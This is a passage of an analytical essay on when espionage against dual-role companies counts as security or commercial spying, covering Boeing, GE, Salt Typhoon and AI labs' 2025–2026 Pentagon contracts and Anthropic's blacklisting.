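Keeler describes in the most detail how this worked with Tolkachev's documents. An unnamed Air Force officer checked the material and sometimes built hardware from the stolen blueprints in a home laboratory that the Air Force placed under armed guard. The officer then went to the general in charge of Air Force procurement and changed what contractors were building. This is one man's recollection, but it fits Royden's account of the reversed fighter electronics package.

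A critic could fairly say that Raytheon or Lockheed profits from such spying much as a Chinese aircraft maker profits from the F-35 files. The usual answer is that the Air Force is the beneficiary and the contractor only its supplier. Keeler's account partly supports this. When a contractor had taken improvements further than the Soviet threat required, the officer cut back its work. Contractors would presumably have earned much of the money that Tolkachev saved the Pentagon, which counts against the idea that the operation was meant to enrich them. They may not have seen the documents, since the officer could have given them new specifications without explaining their source.

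The companies would still have kept some of the gain. A contractor that learns how to defeat a Soviet radar can use that knowledge in aircraft it later sells abroad. Dujmovic cites Hoffman's tally of American fighters shooting down 48 Soviet-built aircraft over Iraq and the Balkans without a loss, a record that helps to sell fighters. He also cites Hoffman's argument that Tolkachev's intelligence was one of many causes. Neither Royden nor Keeler mentions any rule that kept contractors from using such knowledge in their exports.

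The American position holds up against this objection only if the rule depends on the purpose of a transfer. The Pentagon's use of Tolkachev's documents would violate a ban on every transfer to a company, but not a ban on transfers meant to give companies a commercial advantage, because the exports were a by-product of arming the Air Force. China can make the same argument about the F-35 files and any export sales that follow from them.

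Neither PPD-28 nor the order that replaced its rule distinguishes between stealing a design to copy a weapon and stealing it to counter one. American officials might still draw that distinction, arguing that they steal designs to counter foreign weapons while China steals them to copy. Copying is somewhat better evidence of a commercial motive, because a copied aircraft can be sold in competition with the original. But a country that copies a fighter for its own air force is protecting its security in the ordinary sense. The United States has also benefited from other countries' engineering work, and American officers praised Tolkachev for saving them years of research.

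Washington could still object if Beijing gave the F-35 files to a manufacturer to help it take a foreign order away from Lockheed. A Chinese official would probably respond by citing the Amazon radar contract, which an American arms maker won after American spies targeted its French rival. Washington's reply would depend heavily on Woolsey's assurance that the agencies never gave such information to the American bidder.

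## Firms that serve both the military and the market

Lockheed Martin, which lost the F-35 files, sells nearly everything it makes to governments, but many companies that interest foreign spies are dual-role firms, which sell to the military or intelligence agencies and also to ordinary customers. Boeing builds fighters and airliners, GE Aviation (now GE Aerospace) makes engines for both, and telephone companies carry military and civilian calls. The rule described so far for arms makers covers only part of what these companies own.

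### Dual-role firms and dual-use technology

A dual-role firm sells to both military and civilian customers. People often confuse this with making dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian applications. A company that sold bombers and airliners with no important part in common would be a dual-role firm without a dual-use product. A toolmaker that sold only to car factories would have no military customers, but its machines would be dual-use if they could also cut missile parts. Large aerospace firms are usually dual-role and make dual-use products. GE and a French partner, for example, built the CFM56, one of the most common airliner engines, around the core of the engine that powers the B-1 bomber.

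A target test would make all of Boeing's files legitimate espionage targets because Boeing is a defense contractor. A content test would cover only information with a military use, such as the design of an airliner wing that could also go on a bomber. The prices Boeing quotes to airlines have no military use, so they would be legitimate targets under the first test but not the second.

It can be hard to tell from a document whether its contents are dual-use. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, retells the journalist John Fialka's account of China's dealings with the American aircraft maker McDonnell. In return for buying its airliners, China demanded the right to build larger and larger pieces of them. As Chinese factories learned to make nose cones and fuselages, new Chinese fighters began to have better-made fuselages and aluminum skins.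 This was a condition of sale, not a theft, but it shows that instructions for building an airliner can be useful to an air force even if they never mention a weapon.

### Two files from one aircraft maker

Suppose Chinese spies copy two sets of files from Boeing, one on the C-17 military transport and the other on the wing of an airliner. In reality, Su Bin's associates did steal files on the C-17.

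The target test cannot distinguish between these thefts, because both files came from Boeing. If Boeing's military work makes it a security target, the test would allow China to steal the airliner's wing design to help a Chinese manufacturer win orders from airlines, which American officials condemn. Treating Boeing as a commercial target because it sells to airlines would put the C-17 off limits too, although American agencies would have few qualms about spying on a Russian military transport.

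The content test does better here, since one file describes a military aircraft and the other a civilian one, but it fails when a single design serves both purposes. The U.S. Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft, which hunts submarines, is a modified Boeing 737, so a good deal of the data on the airliner also applies to the P-8. Williams, in *The ‘China, Inc.+’ Challenge to Cyberspace Norms*, mentions a 2016 hack of an Australian defense contractor that exposed information on the P-8. The attackers used tools that Chinese hackers favor, though the Australian government did not publicly blame anyone.

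The recipient is an uncertain guide for a different reason, since a company may want the information for a military purpose. If the C-17 file goes to Chinese officers who want to estimate how quickly American troops could reach Asia, both the recipient and the purpose are military. If it goes to a state manufacturer designing a transport for the Chinese air force, the recipient is a company but the purpose is still military. The purpose test classifies both cases as military. It also works for the wing design, which is commercial when it helps to sell airliners and military when engineers use it for a patrol aircraft.

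### Whether a share of revenue could decide

The target test might still work if it considered how much of a company's work is military. For example, a firm could count as a security target once it earns some fixed share of its revenue from armed forces.

A threshold based on the military share of revenue would work badly, as Boeing shows. According to its annual reports, Boeing's defense division brought in about a quarter of the company's revenue in 2018 and about a third in 2019. (Both figures somewhat understate the military share, because a separate services division also has military customers.) The share rose because airliner sales fell by more than 40 percent after regulators grounded the 737 MAX, while defense sales barely changed. A 30 percent threshold would therefore have made Boeing a legitimate target in 2019 because of a fault in an airliner.

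GE Aviation poses the opposite problem. It makes engines for American fighters, but military engines accounted for only about 13 percent of its revenue in 2019. The 30 percent threshold would therefore bar foreign spies from targeting its fighter engines while allowing them to steal Boeing's airliner prices. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would allow them to target the fighter engines, but also everything GE makes for airlines. No threshold would solve this problem, because it would apply to a whole company rather than to the particular files a spy steals.

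Nothing in the American texts or in known American operations suggests such a threshold either. The NSA broke into Huawei partly to find out what ties it had to the Chinese army, so it cannot have been waiting for proof of a certain level of army business. The military share of a company's revenue is still useful evidence of what spies wanted from it. If they rob a firm that earns nothing from any army, they probably weren't after military secrets, whereas a theft from Lockheed probably had a military purpose. With Boeing or GE, investigators can infer little from it until they know which files the spies took.

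### The GE Aviation case

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, made the best-documented attempt to steal from a dual-role firm. In *United States v. Xu*, a federal appeals court opinion, Davis (2024) describes him as a deputy division director in Jiangsu province who was responsible for obtaining both military and commercial aviation technology.

From 2013, Xu and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China, paying their travel costs and an additional sum. Before each visit, Xu met engineers connected with state-owned aviation companies or a university in Nanjing to discuss the technology they wanted. Afterward, the engineers judged the value of what he had collected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes ministry officers hacking or copying computers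 in hotel rooms while the guests were out at dinner. Xu's targets included employees of Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran.

Xu wanted GE's composite fan module, which sits at the front of its large jet engines and which no other company had managed to duplicate. In March 2017 David Zheng, a GE engineer, received an invitation through LinkedIn to speak in Nanjing. Before the trip he downloaded five GE training documents without permission. He gave his talk and took $3,500. The FBI interviewed him that November, and he agreed to cooperate. Xu then asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer, and later for the files themselves. In April 2018 Xu traveled to Belgium to collect them, carrying $7,000 in cash and blank memory cards, and the police arrested him there.

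A jury convicted him in November 2021 of economic espionage and trade secret charges, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. The appeals court upheld the result in July 2024. It rejected his arguments again in an amended opinion that August, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024).

Because GE sells to both military and commercial customers, the target test is useless here. The information at issue was mostly commercial. Zheng's documents were export-controlled, but that only means sending them abroad required a license. Very large fans suit airliners and big military transports, while fighter engines use much smaller ones, though skill in making composite parts could be useful for either size. The likely recipients were the state-owned companies whose engineers had helped choose the technology.

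The court had unusually good evidence of purpose. Prosecutors had shown that China wanted to build its own airliner and advanced engines and to make its state-owned firms more competitive with foreign ones, and that it used the ministry's spies to pursue these goals. The trial judge found that Xu intended to cause GE financial harm. This is close to the intent described in the 2015 agreement. But Xu tried to get GE's designs by recruiting an employee rather than by hacking, so the attempt probably did not break China's promise.

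Xu's sentencing illustrates another difference between security and commercial espionage. His sentence depended partly on how much money he had meant GE to lose. Prosecutors wanted to use the cost of developing an engine, roughly $100 million. The judge instead assumed that a Chinese competitor had taken 1 percent of GE's commercial engine business for one year, and arrived at $50,094,000, which implies annual profits of about $5 billion. Saved development costs are a poor sign of commercial espionage, because an air force can save them too, as the Pentagon did when it credited Tolkachev with sparing it years of research. Although the judge was applying sentencing guidelines and not espionage doctrine, his measure fits the doctrine because only a competitor can take airline sales from GE.

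American officials presented the case as military as well as commercial. FBI Director Christopher Wray said that China wanted the secrets to advance its "commercial and military aviation efforts", and in the same statement accused it of trying to put American companies out of business. The Justice Department said that Xu had talked openly about obtaining American military information. He had also handled Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago who collected background reports on possible recruits and later joined the U.S. Army. Xu was therefore doing conventional intelligence work as well as stealing for industry, so one cannot tell from his job title which kind of operation he was running in a given case.

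Xu served only a small part of his sentence after the trial. In November 2024 President Biden released him, Ji and a third Chinese prisoner in a swap that brought three Americans home, Fox News reported. The warrant, *Executive Grant of Clemency* (Biden, 2024), gives "the national interest" as the reason. The swap doesn't establish that Washington had come to see Xu as an ordinary spy of the kind governments often trade, because the third prisoner was a man whom prosecutors had charged over child pornography.

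### Salt Typhoon and the telephone carriers

Telephone carriers present a different problem, because the hackers known as Salt Typhoon were mainly interested in the carriers' customers. American investigators attribute the campaign to China, which denies involvement. The campaign came to light in 2024 but had been running since at least 2019. *‘Salt Typhoon’ Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms* (Nusca, 2025) names AT&T, Verizon and Lumen among the victims. *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (Defense One, 2025) reports that the FBI had notified at least 600 organizations that the hackers were interested in their systems.

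The hackers sought records of when many customers' calls and texts took place and who received them. They obtained the audio of calls and the content of texts from a much smaller group, many of whom worked in government or politics, according to Fortune (2024). Donald Trump and JD Vance were among the targets. The hackers also got into the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The Washington Examiner's *China’s ‘Salt Typhoon’ telecom hack has sent shockwaves* points out that Beijing could learn from these systems which of its spies the Americans were watching.

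Officials disagreed about whether Salt Typhoon was ordinary espionage, partly because they were talking about different parts of the operation. CyberScoop's *The Congressional remedy for Salt Typhoon* reports that intelligence officials considered targeting senior politicians to be within the bounds of traditional espionage. Trump had reason to take the matter personally, yet he has answered questions about Chinese hacking by saying that the United States does it too. Defense One (2026) quotes his account of telling Xi in May 2026, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don’t know about".

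The FBI took a harder line, objecting to the operation's breadth. In February 2025 Cynthia Kaiser, a senior official in its cyber division, complained of a "gigantic and seemingly indiscriminate collection" of call records. CyberScoop's *Salt Typhoon telecom breach remarkable for its ‘indiscriminate’ targeting, FBI official says* (2025) reports that she asked her audience to imagine China stealing information about them when they were 13. In August 2025 Brett Leatherman, who ran the division's cyber operations, said the campaign went "well outside the norms of cyberspace operations". According to the Daily Herald, he said this because China had let private companies working for its army and its intelligence service choose their own targets. The result was an excessive number of victims in industries as varied as hotels and transportation.

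Kaiser's complaint is the same one Barr made about Equifax, and it has the same weakness, since she did not say how American agencies limit their own collection. Leatherman's is better, because a state that says it steals only for its security has to decide what its security requires, and it cannot have done so if it leaves that decision to contractors. The range of industries proves less than he suggested, because hotels and airlines have records of where people travel, which any intelligence service would want. Leatherman himself also described the campaign as cyber espionage in the remarks Nusca quotes.

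None of these officials alleged that China had stolen from the carriers to help Chinese telephone companies, so Salt Typhoon was security espionage by the American definition. The FBI was objecting to how widely and carelessly the hackers carried it out. Washington responded with sanctions, as it had after SolarWinds. The Congressional Research Service notes that it sanctioned a Chinese individual and a cybersecurity company in January 2025. Later that year Jamil Jaffer, who heads a national security institute at George Mason University, told a Senate committee that adversaries "don't know where our red lines are". The very different descriptions of the operation by the president and the FBI help explain that uncertainty.

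The campaign also reached targets that are clearly not dual-role. In January 2026, news broke that Salt Typhoon had compromised e-mail systems used by the staff of House committees, including those on intelligence and the armed services, according to Stanford FSI's *When Congress gets hacked*. Clapper's acceptance of the OPM breach would clearly apply to this one too.

The hackers targeted the carriers for the information passing through their networks, and the carriers' government contracts had very little to do with it. A telephone company with no federal business would still carry a senator's calls, so the hackers would have had the same reason to break in. The NSA had reasoned the same way about Huawei's customers.

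| Theft | Purpose | Recipient | Target | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-17 data, to build transports for China's air force | Security | A state company, so commercial on a literal reading | No clear answer | Security |
| Airliner wing, to build a competing airliner | Commercial | Commercial | No clear answer | Commercial, unless a military version exists |
| GE's fan module | Mostly commercial | Commercial | No clear answer | Mostly commercial |
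| Carriers, for officials' calls | Security | Security | No clear answer | Security |

The target test fails in all four cases because every victim has both military and commercial customers. The recipient test gives the wrong answer for the C-17, and the content test does so whenever a civilian design has a military version. The purpose test gives a usable answer in every case, but only because each case has one purpose that clearly outweighs the others.

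### When a state has two purposes

Many thefts have no single purpose. Yu Long worked at the research center of United Technologies, the American company that then owned the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. He applied to a Chinese recruitment program, which asked for supporting documents. ITIF reports that police arrested him in November 2014 as he tried to fly to China with papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35. His stated aim was to "help China to mature its own aircraft engines", which could mean engines for fighters, airliners or both.

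In a hypothetical case, Chinese intelligence officers steal the design of an American engine core and give it to a state company that builds both fighters and airliners. The ministry that ordered the theft wants a fighter engine that no foreign supplier can withhold and an airliner that can take orders away from Boeing. Whether the theft is security or commercial espionage depends on which of three rules applies to mixed motives.

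Under a lenient rule, any genuine security purpose is enough to make the theft legitimate. The fighter engine is such a purpose, so the United States would have no complaint about a broken norm, even if the company went on to sell a thousand airliners. The rule is easy to apply but forbids almost nothing in aerospace, because a government can nearly always find some military aircraft that would benefit. American officials do not seem to accept it. Wray said outright that China had a military as well as a commercial aim in the GE case, and he condemned the theft all the same. (He might have condemned it simply as a crime, but the complaint about driving American companies out of business went further than that.)

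Under a main-purpose rule, the judgment depends on which aim mattered more. This matches the way people usually judge mixed motives, and it would excuse a state whose fighter program incidentally benefited its airlines' suppliers. But the two aims are hard to weigh against each other. The airliner might well bring in more revenue, since airlines buy many more engines than air forces do, while the fighter might be more urgent. Another test is whether the ministry would have ordered the theft if it had no airliner program. If so, security looks like the main purpose. But the ministry might also have ordered the theft for the airliner alone, in which case neither purpose is the main one and the rule gives no answer.

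A strict rule prohibits the theft if the state intended any commercial benefit. Stealing the engine core breaks this rule because the ministry wanted the airliner to compete with Boeing, even if nine-tenths of its interest was in the fighter. A benefit that officials foresaw but did not seek would not count; otherwise the rule would also prohibit the Pentagon's use of Tolkachev's documents. China could comply by giving the design only to the fighter engineers and forbidding its use in airliners, though this would be difficult to enforce inside one company because engineers change jobs and remember what they have read.

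The texts' wording favors the strict rule. The 2015 agreement doesn't make an exception for a state that has another aim besides helping its companies. An operation with both aims would also violate the American rule on signals intelligence, which allows agencies to collect foreign trade secrets "only" for national security. However, "the intent" in the 2015 text could mean the main intent, and the two governments never said otherwise.

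In practice, American officials come closer to following the main-purpose rule. They put great emphasis on the fan module, which was chiefly useful for airliners. When China stole fighter designs that it might one day export, they complained about the damage but mostly did not allege a broken promise. The reason may be limited evidence more than principle. Under the strict rule, a single memo about beating Boeing would be enough to show that the ministry had broken it, but officials rarely have even that. They usually have to guess the purpose from what the spies took and when, which tends to reveal only the most obvious purpose.

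### Williams and the fusion of state and industry

Robert Williams, who wrote with Goldsmith about the weakness of the American norm, has argued that China's system undermines the distinction, a problem he calls "China, Inc.+".

The norm assumes that government and the commercial sector are separate, but Williams argues that they are hard to distinguish in China. State ownership is only part of the reason, and other countries have state-owned firms too. He cites a study of China's hundred largest private firms, which found that the founder or controller of 95 of them was or had been a member of a central or local party-state organization. Any organization with more than three Communist Party members must set up a party committee. Private firms also receive subsidies and carry out government policy much as state-owned firms do. If a spy gives such a firm a stolen file, it is unclear whether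 he has helped a company or another arm of the state.

The "plus" refers to China's very broad legal definition of national security. If party leaders believe that giving stolen secrets to a manufacturer serves national security in this sense, Williams thinks it is unclear whether they have the intent that the 2015 agreement prohibits. The policy of military-civil fusion, which deliberately draws on civilian industry for military purposes, adds to the problem. Clapper's version of the norm, which forbids stealing trade secrets to make companies more competitive, therefore requires China to separate security aims from commercial ones, though its system is designed to combine them. Williams doubts that the party-state is willing or able to do so.

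The best reply is that fusion blurs who owns and directs a company but not the difference between its military and commercial customers. Boeing and a Chinese manufacturer compete for an airline's order regardless of who appoints their managers, but the only company allowed to build a fighter for the Chinese air force is not competing with Lockheed when it delivers one. An official who steals Boeing's wing design to help the Chinese manufacturer win orders is still acting for that purpose, even if he regards the airliner as vital to national security. Fusion is therefore a serious objection to the recipient and target tests, which depend on what kind of organization a company is, but a much weaker one to the purpose test.

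China's behavior gives this reply some support. The cybersecurity firm FireEye counted 60 network compromises by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016. China would have found it hard to cut back on commercial theft alone if it could not tell it from other kinds. However, the figures do not separate commercial theft from other kinds, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become stealthier. Xu's approach to GE in 2017 also shows that China still wanted commercial secrets, at least where it could get them without hacking.

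The reply works less well for the engine core. Fusion encourages companies to use the same engineers and the same stolen design for a fighter and an airliner, so both purposes are real and nobody, perhaps not even the ministry, could say which came first. What China may take then depends almost entirely on which of the three rules applies. The lenient rule would allow it to take almost any technology from a dual-role firm, and the strict rule almost none. Under the strict rule, Beijing would reasonably object that it was losing the right to ordinary military espionage because of how it organizes its factories.

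Some American critics of China unintentionally make the lenient rule even more generous. ITIF concludes from military-civil fusion that one can assume any technology given to a Chinese entity will strengthen China's military position against the United States. If so, every theft for a Chinese company would have a security purpose, even the theft of a soda can coating in another case the report covers. ITIF intends this as a warning, but a Chinese official could use the same reasoning to defend such thefts.

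Williams would have Washington keep the norm. He recommends more indictments, possibly sanctions, and frank talks about where each side thinks the limits are, and he warns American officials to expect questions about their own views. He quotes Trump's first-term tweet that "economic security IS national security". The tweet does not amend the narrower definition in the order on signals intelligence, but it makes it difficult for American officials to object if Xi defines security just as broadly.

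## The work AI labs do for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies

AI labs are also dual-role firms. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI sell models to programmers, office workers and the armed forces, and much of their military work starts from the models everyone else uses. Until 2026, the public knew little about that work beyond press releases. Two lawsuits then revealed much more. Journalists filed one to get the contracts, and Anthropic filed the other after the Pentagon blacklisted it.

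### The agreements of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with the four labs, each worth up to $200 million. According to CDAO (2025), the labs would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks instead of answering one question at a time. Doug Matty, who ran the office, listed warfighting, intelligence and business systems among the uses and described the approach as drawing on products already on the market. OpenAI's agreement had become public a month earlier. DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, reported that it covered prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", with "enterprise" being roughly the Pentagon's word for office work.

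The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. All four labs agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon also hoped for "iterative refinement" of the labs' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That phrase could mean tuning separate military copies or improving the models that everyone uses.

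The Pentagon could in turn give the labs test data for military uses, briefings on "operational missions and threats", and its plans for adopting AI. This provision would probably interest a foreign intelligence service most, because it allows the Pentagon's sensitive information to reach people at four technology companies. However, it only permits such sharing, and The Intercept does not report that any particular briefing took place.

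In return, the labs agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and to brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading. They would join tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through. They would also forecast the risks of coming models so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise". Google was to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. Some of these exchanges would be classified. A spy who read a lab's side of these exchanges could learn which models were coming and what the Pentagon meant to do with them, neither of which he could learn from a stolen model.

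Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The clauses on advice and briefings support her claim that they worked closely, but are weaker evidence of what the labs built. The agreements were for prototypes, and the government blacked out its descriptions of the products it added later.

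### Onto the classified networks

Anthropic reached the military's classified networks well before its rivals, and dates its work there to June 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of Anthropic's two cases against the government, gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects. This made Anthropic a cleared contractor, like the missile and aircraft makers that DCSA also oversees.

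In February 2026, Claude was still the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. It ran through a partnership with Palantir, a software company that works extensively for the military and intelligence agencies. The other three labs had models only on unclassified systems and had lifted their ordinary safeguards for that use.

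The Intercept obtained an OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help its staff install and use the system. They may be sent to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in regions such as the Pacific and the Middle East. An engineer at one of these headquarters could learn a great deal that never reaches OpenAI's computers.

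The government withheld the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers released on Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over the two companies' contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

On May 1 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with a much larger group of companies. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that develops AI models. Their products would run on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is the tier above it, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Anthropic was not on the list (DefenseScoop,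 2026).

By September some of the new suppliers' models were in service. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, on the users of Maven. Maven is Palantir software that helps commanders combine intelligence and find targets. Michael said its users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He was a central figure in the government's dispute with Anthropic, so his account of how the models compare deserves little weight. But he had no obvious reason to make up the claim that ChatGPT and Grok were running in Maven.

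The May announcement names SpaceX and not xAI because xAI had become part of SpaceX in February. SpaceX was already a major contractor that launches military and intelligence satellites. It therefore owns Grok's weights as well as rocket designs and technical data on government satellites, which foreign intelligence services would want even if Grok did not exist. A break-in at SpaceX could be aimed at the weights or at the rocket and satellite data, and investigators could not tell which from the company's name alone.

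### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute that pushed Anthropic out began in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys.

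On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, dated March 3, was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying the military's national security systems, and Anthropic said the designation affected contractors only where they used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon work.

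Hegseth based this designation on a law that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems through their suppliers. Michael argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. In court, the government largely abandoned that claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

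On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the statute. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but noted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Michael responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Hegseth had designated the company under two laws. Lin had ruled on only one, and a federal appeals court in Washington was hearing the challenge under the other.

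That court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. As of that date, this designation stood and Judge Lin had struck down the other.

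The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, and Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest was due to follow by the end of the month. Anthropic may still hold sensitive material from two years of work on classified networks.

### Use in operations and by intelligence agencies

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to an April order by the D.C. Circuit, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Axios reported that one of these operations was the raid on Nicolás Maduro, then the president of Venezuela. The Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns after the raid, but Anthropic denied this.

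In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Hegseth's announcement of his ban required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so this use was consistent with the announcement, although The Intercept, which relays the report, says it happened despite the ban. It is unclear how much Claude contributed, since "target identification" could mean anything from summarizing reports for an analyst to proposing what to strike.

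xAI seems the most willing of the four to work on weapons. Axios reports that it was the only leading lab to bid in its own right for the Pentagon's contest to develop autonomous drone software. OpenAI had a limited part in another bid, turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and its part excluded drone control and target selection. Axios' sources also said that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification while the other labs were still negotiating.

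The public record contains more about the intelligence agencies' use of AI models than about their contracts with the labs. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that the agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so the company had expressly agreed to support espionage. An agency can get a model through Palantir, a cloud provider or the Pentagon, so the money may not appear in any contract between the agency and a lab.

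The best-known recent case involves Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that month, which Judge Lin cited, the NSA had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a national security risk weeks earlier. Lin found the government's interest in Mythos hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company was a saboteur. To a foreign intelligence service, the reports suggest that Anthropic's newest model may be useful to American spies despite the Pentagon's legal position on the company.

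### What a lab may hold

A lab with military customers may hold four kinds of material, and a thief would get something different from each. Its main asset is the weights of its general models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. Hospitals, software companies and soldiers all use these models, and the Pentagon appears to have contributed little to creating them. If the "iterative refinement" in the 2025 agreements changed the general models, their weights could contain some of what the labs learned from military problems, but there is no public evidence of this.

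Military versions are separate models or settings. Claude Gov differs from the public Claude in what it will do, and not only in who may use it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A spy who stole a government version might therefore get a model that refuses less. (The Intercept also received two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize refusals, but both parties said that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision.)

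A spy could steal the military version of an AI model from organizations other than the lab that trained it. Anthropic trains Claude Gov and presumably keeps a copy, but it also supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and outside cloud companies help test it before deployment. A theft from any of them would yield the same weights without a breach of Anthropic's network.

The third kind of material is government information, including the briefings, test data and plans that the 2025 agreements allow. It is the closest to what a missile maker holds, because the secrets belong to the government. It is also the hardest to assess from outside. Staff may read classified material only at approved sites, so a lab's ordinary office network should contain little of it. That network could still contain unclassified plans and test data, which can also be sensitive.

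Records of what officials ask a model and what it answers could reveal more than the model itself, since an analyst's questions show what he does not know. But Anthropic does not seem to have these records for classified systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it is deployed. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either. In February, one Axios source said the company could see how the military used Claude, and another doubted it. The court's finding is better evidence, because the government had good reason to dispute it and did not. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, which also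 fits the finding.

A spy who wants those records would do better to break into the Pentagon or one of its cloud suppliers than into Anthropic. This may not be true of the other labs. Much less is public about their arrangements, and OpenAI's engineers at a combatant command might see how people there use the system.

Officials also use the commercial products. One told Vincent that he pays for Claude himself and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. He did not say that he enters government information, and he may avoid doing so. But a commercial account holds whatever an official has typed into it, without the protection of a classified network. A foreign intelligence service might want those conversations for the same reason it wanted officials' calls from the telephone companies.

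### The contracts as a share of revenue

The 2025 agreement was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Its $200 million ceiling over two years comes to $100 million a year if spending is spread evenly. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the company had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and expected $10.9 billion in the second, more than its revenue for all of 2025.

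| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Ceiling as a share, at $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Less than $10.9 billion | More than 0.9 percent |
| First half of 2026, partly projected | $15.7 billion | About 0.3 percent |
| Annual rate expected by the end of July 2026 | More than $50 billion | Less than 0.2 percent |

Even the 2025 share is probably no more than a few percent, compared with about 13 percent for GE Aviation's military engines. The share fell because Anthropic's other business grew so fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, reports that this growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. By then the Pentagon had already canceled its contracts with the company.

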